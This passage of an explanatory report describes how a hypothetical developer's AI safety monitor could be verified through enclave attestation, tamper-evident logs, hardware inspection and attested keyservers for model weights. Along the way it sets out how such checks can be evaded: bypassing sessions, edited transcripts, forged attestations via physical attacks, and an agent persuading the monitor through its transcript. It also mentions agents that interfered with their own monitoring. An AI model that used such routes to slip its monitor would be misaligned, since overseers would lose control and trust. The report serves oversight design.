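Larkfield could also cheat by forwarding the nonce to a different, honest server and passing off the reply as its own. To prevent this, the enclave generates a pair of keys when it starts and includes a hash of the public key in its report. The assessor then accepts only messages signed with the matching secret key, which the dishonest server doesn't have. After one attestation, the enclave can sign any number of results with the same key, so the assessor doesn't need a new attestation for each result.

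### What the expected value stands for

If Larkfield supplies the expected measurement itself, a match shows only that the server loaded whatever program Larkfield hashed. That program could be Heron 4 or one that gives every session a clean score, and no one could tell which from the hash alone.

The assessor therefore has to calculate the expected measurement independently, starting from source code that somebody has read. A compiler turns this code into a file of machine instructions. Compiling the same source twice often produces slightly different files, and so different measurements, for instance because the compiler inserts the date or uses a newer version of a library. A reproducible build removes these variations by fixing the exact version of every tool and library. The assessor can then read the source, build it, compute the measurement and compare it with the quote.

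Fully reproducible builds are still unusual, and Gloria Z expects them to be especially difficult for AI software, which tends to be complex and closed. Instead, an outside build service often compiles the program and signs a statement of which source code it used, but the assessor then has to trust that service as well.

The layers beneath the monitor raise the same problem. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) reports that Intel publishes the source of its TDX software with reproducible builds, but that the quality of such disclosures varies a lot between companies. NVIDIA discloses less than Intel. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) had to reconstruct parts of NVIDIA's system by experiment, and concludes that the system's proprietary design and lack of public specifications hinder thorough checking.

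Larkfield may have a good reason not to publish Heron 4's source, since anyone who can study a monitor can look for ways around it. Larkfield could instead show the source to the assessor in confidence. The public would then have to rely on the assessor's reading of the source, which is better than relying on Larkfield's.

A measurement can also leave out things that affect what a program does, such as settings and start-up options. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized this kind of gap in its audit of the enclave system behind WhatsApp's AI features. If Heron 4 read its flagging threshold from an unmeasured file, Larkfield could raise the threshold until nothing was flagged, and every quote would still match. Similarly, if the measurement covered only the small program that loads the monitor's weights, Larkfield could change the weights, and so the monitor's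 verdicts, without changing the measurement.

Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in enclaves, deals with this by including a settings file in the measurement. The first program to start enforces those settings, collects the GPUs' attestations and adds the result to the signed report.

### A guardrail in an enclave

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to a safety process roughly like Larkfield's. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's inputs, actions or replies and blocks those that break its rules. Many small developers now offer agents online and advertise guardrails. Their users can't tell whether the guardrails are on, and the developers don't want to reveal how their agents work.

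In the researchers' design, an open-source wrapper program containing the guardrail starts inside an enclave, which measures it. The developer then loads the private agent into the wrapper. The agent isn't part of the measurement, but its messages and any use it makes of other software have to pass through the wrapper. For each request *x* and response *r*, the wrapper computes

*d* = H(*x*, *r*)

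and the enclave includes *d* in a signed attestation. The user recomputes *d* from the conversation, and checks the measurement against one calculated from the open-source code. If both match, this wrapper produced this response to this request.

The researchers built the system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, whose certificates lead back to Amazon instead of a chip maker. They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and tried two guardrails, one for harmful content and one for factual errors. They simulated cheating by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the response in another 100, and the checks detected every case.

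Responses took 25–38% longer with the enclave than without it. In one of the two tests, the average rose from 2.05 seconds to 2.83. Producing an attestation took about another 0.1 seconds, and a user could verify it in 0.005 seconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much, at 19.2 cents an hour instead of 1.04 cents (about $140 a month instead of $8), because the enclave has to hold the guardrail's entire software environment in memory. The relative increase would probably be much smaller for a company that already runs large servers.

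Jin and colleagues explicitly warn against treating the proof as proof of safety. Their harmful-content guardrail caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Because the guardrail's code is public, a malicious developer can practice against it until the agent's harmful responses get through. A flaw in the wrapper might also let the agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. Because most people can't judge a guardrail by reading its code, Jin and colleagues recommend that users ask for proofs of guardrails that the research community has tested and considers good.

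Their experiment was also limited because the models behind the agent and the harmful-content guardrail ran on outside services, which the wrapper contacted over the internet. The attestation covers the program that called those services, but the user has to decide whether to trust the services themselves. This matters for monitors because if Larkfield attested only the program that sends transcripts to Heron 4's model, the attestation would not cover the model that decides what is suspicious.

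### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-known large system of this kind is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which protects users' privacy. Apple introduced it in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple promises that nobody at the company can see the requests and that its servers keep no data from them afterward. Apple's document *Private Cloud Compute* explains how outsiders can check this.

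Apple records measurements of all the code that runs on these servers in a public, append-only log. It also promises to publish every production version of the software within 90 days of its entry in the log or once the relevant update is available, whichever comes first. Researchers can inspect the software and run a version of it on a Mac. Before sending a request, a user's device asks for a server's attestation and encrypts the request so that only servers running software listed in the log can read it. If Apple installed an unlisted version on a server, devices would not send it requests. Browsers enforce Certificate Transparency in much the same way.

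Outsiders can learn a lot from this arrangement, but they still have to trust Apple partly. Apple publishes the finished software in full but only a subset of the source code, so researchers have to analyze much of the software in compiled form. Apple also designed the chips and the devices that do the checking. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that attestation gives users only limited guarantees here, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys.

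Some of the remaining trust depends on ordinary auditing. Apple photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing it, then checks the server again at the data center while an outside observer watches. As in a Type II audit, an independent auditor examines whether the controls for setting up and protecting the servers operated effectively over a rolling 12-month period. Apple publishes the auditor's reports every quarter. The auditor gives no opinion on Apple's AI services.

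In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centers, using NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only record of every Google machine in the system. For any component that could leak users' data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers. This is a clear improvement on the original design, because no single company could fake the evidence for those components.

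Other companies have gone less far. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips (TPUs). Google relied on an outside auditor for the first release and said it planned to add more attestation later. The auditor, NCC Group (2025), acknowledged limits in its coverage of several components, including part of the attestation. In November 2026 Google announced a TPU that works alongside AMD processors, and TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* calls it Google's first confidential TPU. The choice of processor matters because Google is a frontier developer as well as a chip maker, and if all the attestation keys were Google's, an assessor checking Google would have to take its word.

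Customers can't yet get attested answers from AI models through the usual APIs. Ansari found that none of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered them, although Amazon and Google rent out enclaves. Ansari attributes this to product decisions, since the technology exists, and estimates that if the law required attested answers, providers could comply within two or three years.

These services use attestation to prove that nobody is reading or keeping users' data. A safety monitor has to read everything, but the same method could be used to verify it. Gloria Z suggests adding safety filters and audit logs to the measured software, so that companies could reuse what they have built for privacy. Enforcement is harder for internal agents, because Larkfield owns both the agents and the tools that would have to refuse unlisted software, whereas Apple's customers own the devices that refuse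 to deal with it.

### What can change after launch

The processor measures software as it loads, but the safety process has to work for weeks afterward. Asking for a new quote every minute doesn't solve this, because each quote will contain a new nonce but the same measurement of the start-up program from launch, even if somebody has since taken over the running machine. Birkholz and colleagues caution that a device may have collected the values in its report long before signing them, and that its state may change immediately after it signs.

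This can happen through a bug in the measured software. Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, reports that the security researcher Drinor Selmanaj earned a $150,000 reward for finding a flaw in Private Cloud Compute. An error in a start-up check gave him the highest level of permission on a server and let him divert data connected with users' AI requests. A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show whether it has bugs, and this serious bug was in a system that Apple had built specifically to resist this kind of attack.

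The software may also load new settings or code after the last measurement. Or the program may never be called, since a measurement shows only that it was loaded.

Designers can narrow the gap in several ways. The software can add a hash of anything new to the append-only registers before loading it. Engineers can also leave out anything an intruder would find useful, such as remote login and tools for installing programs. Apple does this, and its own servers refuse to run any code Apple hasn't signed in advance. On Google's machines, Apple also restarts shared software after a short time, which limits how long an intruder can stay.

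Measures like these would help against agents that interfere with their own monitoring, as OpenAI's did. Even with administrator permissions, an agent couldn't log in to an enclave that has no login. It could shut the enclave down, but the monitor's log entries would then stop. If it started an altered copy, the measurement would be different.

None of this guarantees how an AI monitor will behave, even when its software stays the same. Heron 4's score depends on the transcript it reads, so an agent could lower the score by writing something persuasive in the transcript, and the code and weights would still match the assessor's values.

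### An attested Heron 4

Suppose Larkfield moves Heron 4 into enclaves, with its weights and settings included in the measurement. The assessor reads the source, builds it and computes the expected measurement. Whenever an enclave starts, the assessor sends a nonce, checks the quote and records the enclave's new public key.

For each session, Heron 4 then signs a receipt containing a running number, the hash of the transcript and the score. Larkfield adds the receipts to its tamper-evident log. The log's witnesses supply the dates, because many enclaves have no trustworthy clock. Larkfield would not need a new attestation for each session, but it could produce one. At four sessions a second and a tenth of a second per attestation, this would take less than half of one machine's time.

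The receipts solve two problems with the log alone. If one team's server still runs Heron 3, the assessor can tell that its scores aren't Heron 4's, because the assessor never approved its key. And a leftover script can't keep writing "still running" entries after the monitor has stopped, because the signing key exists only inside the enclave.

Other changes at Larkfield would be harder to see:

| What happens at Larkfield | What the assessor sees |
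|---|---|
| Someone raises the threshold in the measured settings | A measurement that doesn't match |
| A new tool starts sessions that never reach Heron 4 | Nothing |
| Someone edits a transcript before Heron 4 reads it | A valid receipt for the edited version |
| Reviewers close flagged sessions without reading them | Nothing |

A receipt shows that Heron 4 scored a particular transcript, but Larkfield supplies the transcript, which may not match what the agent did. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by making the agent act through the wrapper, so that the guardrail receives every action as it happens. Larkfield could do the same, but this would slow its agents down and require trusting a larger and more complicated program.

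The measurement also doesn't show that the settings suit the job. If the threshold is so high that Heron 4 flags one session in a million, staff will get about 10 alerts a month from 10 million sessions, and the attestation will be just as valid as with a sensible threshold. The assessor can at least see the setting and ask Larkfield to justify it. But an enclave can't measure whether anyone reads those 10 alerts. Larkfield could have reviewers sign each decision, but a reviewer can click to sign without reading carefully.

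Coverage remains the largest gap, because sessions that bypass Heron 4 leave no receipts. These sessions can even run on the same server. Gloria Z notes that a hypervisor can start an unmonitored virtual machine next to the attested one. Enclaves can't inspect one another, so the isolation that protects Heron 4 from Larkfield's administrators also prevents it from detecting what else the machine is running.

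## How far the hardware can be trusted when the developer owns it

Larkfield's attested monitor depends on a signing key that Larkfield isn't supposed to be able to reach. Chip makers designed enclaves for cloud customers, who count on the cloud company's guards to keep attackers away from the machines. An assessor checking Larkfield can't count on the guards, because they may work for Larkfield.

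*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attestation identifies the code and the chip but not the chip's location. A server in a guarded data center and an identical one in a private workshop can therefore produce equally valid reports. Intel's and AMD's memory encryption protects an enclave from someone who steals a memory module, but neither company guarantees protection against active tampering with the hardware.

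### The attacks of 2025

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks of the kind that the guarantees exclude. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, worked against Intel's SGX on servers with an older type of memory. The WireTap team then published TEE.fail, which works on servers with current memory and breaks both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel's notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6.

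All three attacks require physical access to the server, and TEE.fail also requires control of its operating system (Schneier, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (2026), a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, the equipment for WireTap and TEE.fail costs about $1,000 or less. WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15, according to the same review. Larkfield has the necessary access to every server it owns, while an intruder would struggle to get it in a large data center.

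The researchers obtained keys that sign attestation reports. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the TEE.fail team as saying that some came from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. An attacker with these keys could also defeat NVIDIA's GPU attestation and run AI workloads without enclave protection. The Ritual engineer's review describes two demonstrations. The TEE.fail team forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's verification system gave it the highest trust rating. The WireTap team used a forged report to join the test network of a blockchain that relies on enclaves, and the network sent them the secret that its privacy depends on.

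Intel (2025) answered that such attacks fall outside the scope of its memory encryption and that it would not list them in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. It did point to a setting on newer processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and it advised anyone relying on an attestation to find out how well the platform is physically protected. AMD plans no mitigations, according to its notice *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chip makers can often fix software attacks on enclaves with an update, but the Ritual engineer expects this weakness to last as long as the affected chips stay in use.

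### What a stolen key does to an attestation

Suppose Larkfield extracts the key from one of its own servers. When the assessor sends a nonce, Larkfield writes a report containing that nonce, the correct measurement for Heron 4 and a public key it chose, then signs the report with the extracted key. The signature traces back to Intel, and every other check passes. Larkfield can then sign receipts for sessions that no monitor has read. The tamper-evident log will preserve those receipts, and its witnesses will sign the checkpoints.

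A leaked key also casts doubt on receipts logged before the leak was discovered. If the assessor learns of the leak in June, the log's timestamps will show when each receipt arrived but not when the key was stolen, so any receipt that depends on that key could be false.

Attestation is still useful on Larkfield's own machines. It would catch an honest mistake, such as a team still using Heron 3. It also makes tampering harder for an AI agent, because the agent can't open a server's case. However, Rezabek and colleagues cite work in which a malicious hypervisor extracted secrets from an enclave without physical access.

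Deliberate fraud becomes harder too, because it takes physical work by employees who might later report it. In *Part II*, a technical report on hardware for verifying AI development, Petrie and Aarne (2025) expect that this risk would lead a company evading domestic rules to involve only a few trusted people. But they note that dozens of employees took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud.

### Putting the machines in someone else's building

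The most direct remedy is for Larkfield to run Heron 4 on machines that another company owns and guards. The assessor then needs evidence that the machines are where Larkfield says they are. Rezabek and colleagues propose combining the enclave's report with one from a separate security chip in the same server. The cloud provider has certified the chip, and software inside the enclave checks that both reports describe the same machine. They built a version on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX.

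The method relies on the cloud provider not to tamper with its own servers. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by tampering. A former Google engineer quoted in the Ritual review makes a similar argument: "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business."

This argument is weaker for some AI developers than for ordinary cloud customers. Hosting at Google, for example, adds no independence when Google is the developer being examined. A provider might also hesitate to expose a developer that brings in a large share of its revenue, a problem that company auditors also face.

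Cloud providers differ in what they will vouch for. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Microsoft signs a statement that an enclave is running in its cloud, but outsiders can't confirm that one layer of Microsoft's software matches the published source. Amazon does the same for its Nitro Enclaves by signing their attestations, but these enclaves don't encrypt memory and give no protection against an Amazon insider with physical access. Google offered no such signature for its standard TDX and SEV-SNP machines, though it was reportedly working on one. Smaller hosts offered none either.

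Intel has specified a way for any host to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools for this weren't available when the review appeared. Such a statement would show who has custody of the machine, but the assessor would still have to judge how well the host guards it.

### Revoking keys and sealing machines

A chip maker can revoke a key it knows has leaked, and the assessor's software will then reject reports signed with that key. This works well after a software flaw, because the maker can fix the flaw and issue new keys. After a physical attack, however, the owner still has the same vulnerable chip and can extract the new key too. Revocation also depends on somebody discovering the theft, and Larkfield would have no reason to report a theft it had committed.

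Tamper-evident enclosures make it more likely that somebody will notice tampering. They range from numbered seals and cameras to a case with a fine conductive mesh in its walls, whose electrical properties change if anyone cuts through it. Petrie and Aarne distinguish these from tamper-responsive enclosures, which detect an intrusion and immediately erase the keys or permanently disable the chip. Four commercial security devices hold the highest rating under the US standard for such protection. Nobody has publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures.

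AI hardware is also harder to seal than a small security device. A single NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure. The machines need frequent repair too. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 GPUs that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or almost nine times a day. Hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. If staff have to break seals every day to replace parts, a broken seal is poor evidence of cheating. Larkfield could reduce this problem by sealing only the machines that run Heron 4 and keeping spares inside the enclosure.

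### Examining chips at random

Inspectors can open a random selection of machines, check the seals and scan the chips. Scanning is most informative when the chip's design is public, because inspectors can compare the circuits with the design and look for hidden additions. A scan may not reveal that someone stole a key, since a key can be copied without changing the chip. The seals and camera footage are likely to be better evidence of theft.

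Random inspection is much better at finding widespread tampering than a single case. Suppose Heron 4 runs on 100 servers, and inspectors choose ten at random and always recognize tampering. The chance that their sample includes at least one tampered server is over 99.9% if Larkfield has tampered with 50 servers, but 10% if it has tampered with one.

This matters because one stolen key may be enough to forge reports. The assessor can limit the damage by counting receipts per processor, using the unique identifier in Intel's reports. If the 100 servers share the work equally, each scores about 100,000 sessions a month, and a processor with many more receipts than that would look suspicious. Larkfield could then fake only about 1% of its receipts with one key, but it could choose which sessions to fake and might pick the ones it most wanted to hide.

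### Two makers' chips checking each other

Larkfield could also run Heron 4 on chips from two manufacturers and compare the results. This would protect against a chip maker that is dishonest or acting under government pressure. Gloria Z considers dependence on chip makers one of the hardest problems with enclaves, because anyone who can certify a key can produce valid reports without having the chip.

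Using machines with chips from two makers gives much less protection if both are in the developer's building. The TEE.fail attack worked against both Intel and AMD, so the developer would only have to attack two servers instead of one. At least one machine needs to be somewhere the developer can't tamper with it, such as with an independent host or under the assessor's guard.

The Ritual engineer notes that adding operators makes a result more trustworthy, because a single honest operator can reveal a discrepancy, but makes secrets less safe, because any operator can leak them. If two hosts process Larkfield's transcripts, a breach at either one could expose the transcripts.

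*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya, takes this approach further, for an agreement between rival states. Neither side has to trust a chip the other made. Devices from separate supply chains repeat the important calculations and compare answers, while cameras, sensors and possibly guards watch the equipment. Cankaya assumes that seals can't give full assurance against a highly capable state and uses them only as an extra layer.

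A mismatch between devices could come from cheating, a software bug or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches, and to test the system to learn what its ordinary errors look like.

### FlexHEG and the Interlock

The most ambitious proposal would build the checking into the AI hardware. Petrie and Aarne's report, part of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), describes a design with two main components. A small "guarantee processor" monitors how an AI chip is used and checks this against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects the processor and the chip from tampering. Without revealing the model or its data, the processor can then sign a certificate that the rules were followed.

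The security chip's design would be open, so people who distrust the manufacturer could study it and check randomly chosen chips against it. Open designs for security chips already exist, and Gloria Z notes that some are in commercial products such as Chromebooks. The rules could also be updated if an agreed number of parties signed each change.

In the strongest version, a device called the Interlock sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter or leave the AI chip. It works in four steps:

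1. Data arriving for the AI chip passes through the Interlock, where the guarantee processor can read it.
2. The AI chip does its work. The Interlock treats it as a sealed box, so nobody has to trust or understand the chip's internal design.
3. The Interlock encrypts the results before they leave the enclosure, so that only approved machines can read them.
4. The guarantee processor combines its records with those from other machines and checks whether the whole job followed the rules.

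Unlike an ordinary enclave, which can't monitor what else is running on its server, an Interlock would monitor everything that passes to and from its AI chip. For Larkfield, this might eventually reveal agent sessions that bypassed Heron 4. Petrie and Aarne suggest building the Interlock into the network card, which already carries traffic between machines and is easier to replace than the AI chip. But some activity inside a server doesn't pass through the network card, so this version would have to check that activity by reading samples of the AI chip's memory. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting traffic at the network card would take computing power equal to about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100's, and that encrypting the faster links between GPUs would take about 3%.

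### Why tamper evidence may be enough

Petrie and Aarne accept tamper-evident enclosures for checking what a developer has already done. These enclosures don't have to stop every attack, as long as tampering with many machines would be detected. They are also simpler, since they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. But a developer could openly break a promise about future use, so enforcing such a promise would take an enclosure that disables the chip before anyone can remove the controls.

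The reasoning assumes that a cheater wants to stay hidden. Cankaya uses a standard condition from cryptography, under which cheating doesn't pay if

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > expected gain

The penalty for being caught matters as much as the quality of the seal. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a 10% chance of detection makes the expected penalty for one violation at most $100,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. Tamper evidence would deter such a company only if being caught also meant losing customers, contracts or permission to operate, or if penalties for multiple violations added up.

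Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, similarly argues that absolute tamper-proofing is the wrong standard, even for treaties. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines records, seals, cameras and inspections so that cheating is likely to be detected.

FlexHEG is still far from ready for use. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but the one prototype they describe measures a chip's power consumption and is not a complete system. In April 2026, Ansari described FlexHEG as plausible but still lacking a working prototype, and no complete version appears to exist as of late 2026.

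Petrie and Aarne estimate that a major outside effort would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four main parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. If the parts fit existing hardware easily, deployment could follow in two to four years. Building FlexHEG into new AI chips and waiting for them to replace older chips would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years from the time a manufacturer started work.

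### Who has to be honest

Each arrangement leaves the assessor trusting different parties with the hardware:

| Arrangement | Chip maker | Cloud provider | Developer | Inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave in Larkfield's building | Must protect its keys | Not involved | Must not tamper with the machines | Not involved |
| Enclave at a cloud provider | Must protect its keys | Must guard the machines and vouch for them truthfully | Has no physical access | Optional |
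| Sealed enclave at Larkfield, inspected at random | Must protect its keys | Not involved | Could still tamper on a small scale | Must be honest and skilled |
| Two makers' enclaves at two cloud providers | One of the two must be honest | The one hosting that maker's chip must be honest | Has no physical access | Optional |
| FlexHEG with an open design | Needs less trust, since others can check its work | Not involved | Could still tamper on a small scale | Must be honest and skilled |

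For Larkfield, an independent cloud provider is probably the best option now. Heron 4 needs far fewer machines than the agents it monitors, so Larkfield could move the monitor to the provider and keep everything else in its own data centers. It would have to send the provider all 10 million transcripts a month, and the assessor would still depend on Larkfield to send the right ones.

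## Showing that access to model weights is restricted

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without a monitor, so Larkfield's other claims depend partly on its fifth, that reading the weights requires two people's approval. An assessor can check who asked for access and who approved it. But the claim also implies that there is no other way to read the weights, and an assessor can't confirm that from records of approved requests.

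### What developers say they do

Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, when it released its Claude Opus 4 model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to the model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists this rule among ten notable controls. Holders of privileged cloud accounts also have to log in again every hour. Only approved devices can log in to systems that contain weights, and technical restrictions prevent anyone from saving weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter.

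Another control limits how fast data can leave the network, which helps because the weights are large. Suppose Larkfield's latest model takes up 2 terabytes. Over a 1-gigabit connection, a thief could copy it in about four and a half hours. If Larkfield capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, the copy would take more than 18 days, giving the security team much longer to notice. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it expected them to become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

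Anthropic says its protections aren't designed to stop "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as people who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That includes everyone entitled to use the two-person procedure. An assessor could confirm that the procedure operates, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it would stop a determined employee who is allowed to use it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt controls that restrict even a company's CEO once AI can automate research, but Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting that standard on its own.

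*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentator's reading of Anthropic's report, notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version and did not say which six. There are good security reasons for this, but an assessor would need the full version to know what Anthropic is claiming.

Restricting access to the weights is also different from restricting use of the model. In April 2026, according to the same commentary, contractors at outside vendors obtained a key that let them use several Anthropic models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Nobody accessed the weights, so a claim that access to them was restricted would have stayed true.

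### A key that only approved software can get

If Larkfield encrypts the weights, a thief needs the key as well as the files. A keyserver can hold this key, often in dedicated security hardware, and decrypt data on request without revealing the key. Access then depends on the keyserver's policy, which lists who or what may request decryption and under which conditions.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written by Anthropic with a security company, describes how to make that policy depend on attestation. Confidential inference means running a trained model inside an enclave, so that the machine's operator can't see the weights, the users' data or both. Larkfield could adapt the design to its own claims as follows:

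1. **Encrypt the weights.** Larkfield encrypts them with a data key, and then encrypts the data key with a second key that never leaves the keyserver. It can keep the encrypted files in ordinary cloud storage.
2. **Start the loader.** A server starts an enclave containing a small program that can load and run the model. The enclave's measurement covers this program, its access rules and the public key of the attested Heron 4.
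3. **Ask for the key.** The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. It sends the keyserver the encrypted data key and an attestation that includes its temporary public key.
4. **Check the request.** The keyserver checks that the attestation is genuine and that the measurement is on its approved list.
5. **Record the release.** The keyserver writes the request to the tamper-evident log and waits for a receipt. If the log is unavailable, it releases nothing.
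6. **Release the key.** The keyserver decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's temporary public key and sends it back. Only that enclave can open it.
7. **Run the model.** The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory. Before each new step in a session, the loader requires a signed receipt showing that Heron 4 has scored the transcript so far.

Larkfield's servers may start hundreds of times a month, so two people can't realistically approve every start. Two people sign each new version of the loader onto the approved list, and the keyserver releases the key to any genuine enclave running that version. A researcher who needs to examine the weights directly would need two signatures for that request, and would work in an enclave that provides analysis tools but no way to copy the files out.

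The seventh step goes beyond the Pattern Labs paper. In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post about the same work, Anthropic suggests that it may one day require "a signature from a safety classifier in order to run inference". Attestation alone can't reveal sessions that bypass Heron 4, but with this requirement those sessions would stop before the model took its next step. An assessor could then say that this encrypted copy can't run without the monitor, as long as the hardware and the loader work as intended.

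Showing Heron 4 a doctored transcript also becomes harder, because the transcript comes from the program that runs the model. The loader still can't verify that the results an agent receives from other software are real.

The drawback is that Larkfield's agents stop whenever Heron 4 does. They would also have to wait for a score before each step, so Larkfield might prefer to check only steps that use other software. Either way, engineers facing an outage will want a way around the rule.

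### Who controls the keyserver

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the keyserver's policy can, in effect, decrypt the weights. If one Larkfield administrator can add a measurement to the approved list, that person can bypass the two-approval rule alone. The log therefore has to record every policy change as well as every release, and policy changes should also require two people's approval.

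If Larkfield retires a loader because of a security flaw but leaves its measurement on the list, an attacker could start the flawed version and have it request the key. The attestation would be valid because it correctly identifies software that Larkfield once approved.

A keyserver run by a cloud provider is convenient, but the provider could use it to decrypt the weights. A keyserver on the developer's own machines avoids that risk but is harder to build securely. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe running the keyserver inside an enclave, so the key never exists outside protected memory. They note that the research organization RAND effectively requires this for its two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand state-backed attackers.

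None of these arrangements makes the keyserver independent of Larkfield. Anthropic says it is exploring designs in which other parties check the trusted code and run their own keyservers. If an outside body ran Larkfield's keyserver, Larkfield couldn't quietly approve a loader without Heron 4. But a failure at that body could shut down Larkfield's products, so Larkfield would probably want a backup, which the assessor would also have to check.

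A forged attestation could fool a keyserver, as one fooled the blockchain network in the WireTap test. If the keyserver then released a data key to the forged enclave, the weights would be permanently exposed, which is more damaging than a false monitoring receipt that misrepresents one session. An independent keyserver is therefore most useful when the enclaves are also in a building that Larkfield doesn't control.

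### What companies have built

The main parts of this design exist, though companies have mostly built them for other purposes. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture that lets a model's owner keep exclusive control of its weights while the model runs on a customer's machines. Cohere, an AI company, offers a service called Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the service is meant to hide customers' prompts and responses from everyone involved in running the model, including Cohere.

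Anthropic's version uses a small trusted loader on a separate virtual machine. Most of the surrounding software can change often without affecting security, because only the loader handles decrypted data. The loader accepts only programs signed by a build server, which checks that several engineers have reviewed the code. When it published the design, Anthropic described the work as early research and didn't promise to turn it into a product.

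The company also acknowledged that some AI chips didn't fully support confidential computing, so the design relied on the companies hosting the machines to secure the buildings and the hypervisors. That reliance gives less assurance as a developer begins to host its own models. In October 2026 Anthropic (2026) added goals for data center security to its published safety roadmap, explaining that they matter more as it builds its own data centers. It also planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

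No developer appears to have announced a system that releases a frontier model's key only to software that includes a safety monitor.

### What an assessor can test

An assessor can start by comparing the keyserver's policy with Larkfield's list of permitted staff. The policy should come directly from the keyserver, since a spreadsheet of permitted staff may leave out automated accounts. Every release in the log should match a permitted person or an approved measurement, with valid signatures from the right approvers. The assessor should also look for people who still have permission after leaving the company or changing jobs.

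This comparison covers only requests that people have already made. To find out what the system would refuse, the assessor can make requests that ought to fail:

| Test | What it would mean if it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ask with one approval | The keyserver doesn't enforce the rule |
| Ask with two approvals from one person's two accounts | The rule counts accounts, not people |
| Use a permission that expired yesterday | Permissions don't expire as claimed |
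| Ask from a loader with one line changed | The keyserver doesn't check measurements properly |
| Ask from a retired loader | Someone could still exploit its old flaws |
| Switch off Heron 4 and continue a session | The model can run unmonitored |

The test machine doesn't need a copy of the encrypted weights for the first five tests, so a wrongly released key would do little harm as long as Larkfield replaced it afterward. The assessor should also check that each refusal appears in the log and that someone at Larkfield receives an alert. A test of the outgoing traffic limit can use a large file of random data.

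Emergency overrides need separate attention because they are meant to bypass the ordinary rules. The assessor should read the record of each one to see who used it, why, how long it lasted and who reviewed it. Bypasses can be a concern even at careful companies. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks.

In Anthropic's contractor gap, the override that turned off the biological weapons filters also turned off the logging of anything they would have flagged, according to ai.rud.is. An assessor who searched those logs for problems would have found none. At Larkfield, no override should be able to disable the log. The assessor can test this by asking staff to use an override.

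### Copies made earlier

These tests can show that the keyserver refuses improper requests, but not that nobody already has the weights. A single unencrypted copy made before Larkfield set up the keyserver would disprove the claim that no other copy exists. That copy would need no key, so using it would leave no entry in the release log, and it could run without Heron 4.

AI development normally produces such copies. Engineers save snapshots during training in case a run fails, and move finished models between clusters for testing. Developers may also send their models to several cloud companies. Anthropic's main models, for example, run on services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that insecure backups could defeat the confidentiality their design provides, and that weights normally exist unencrypted before they enter the system.

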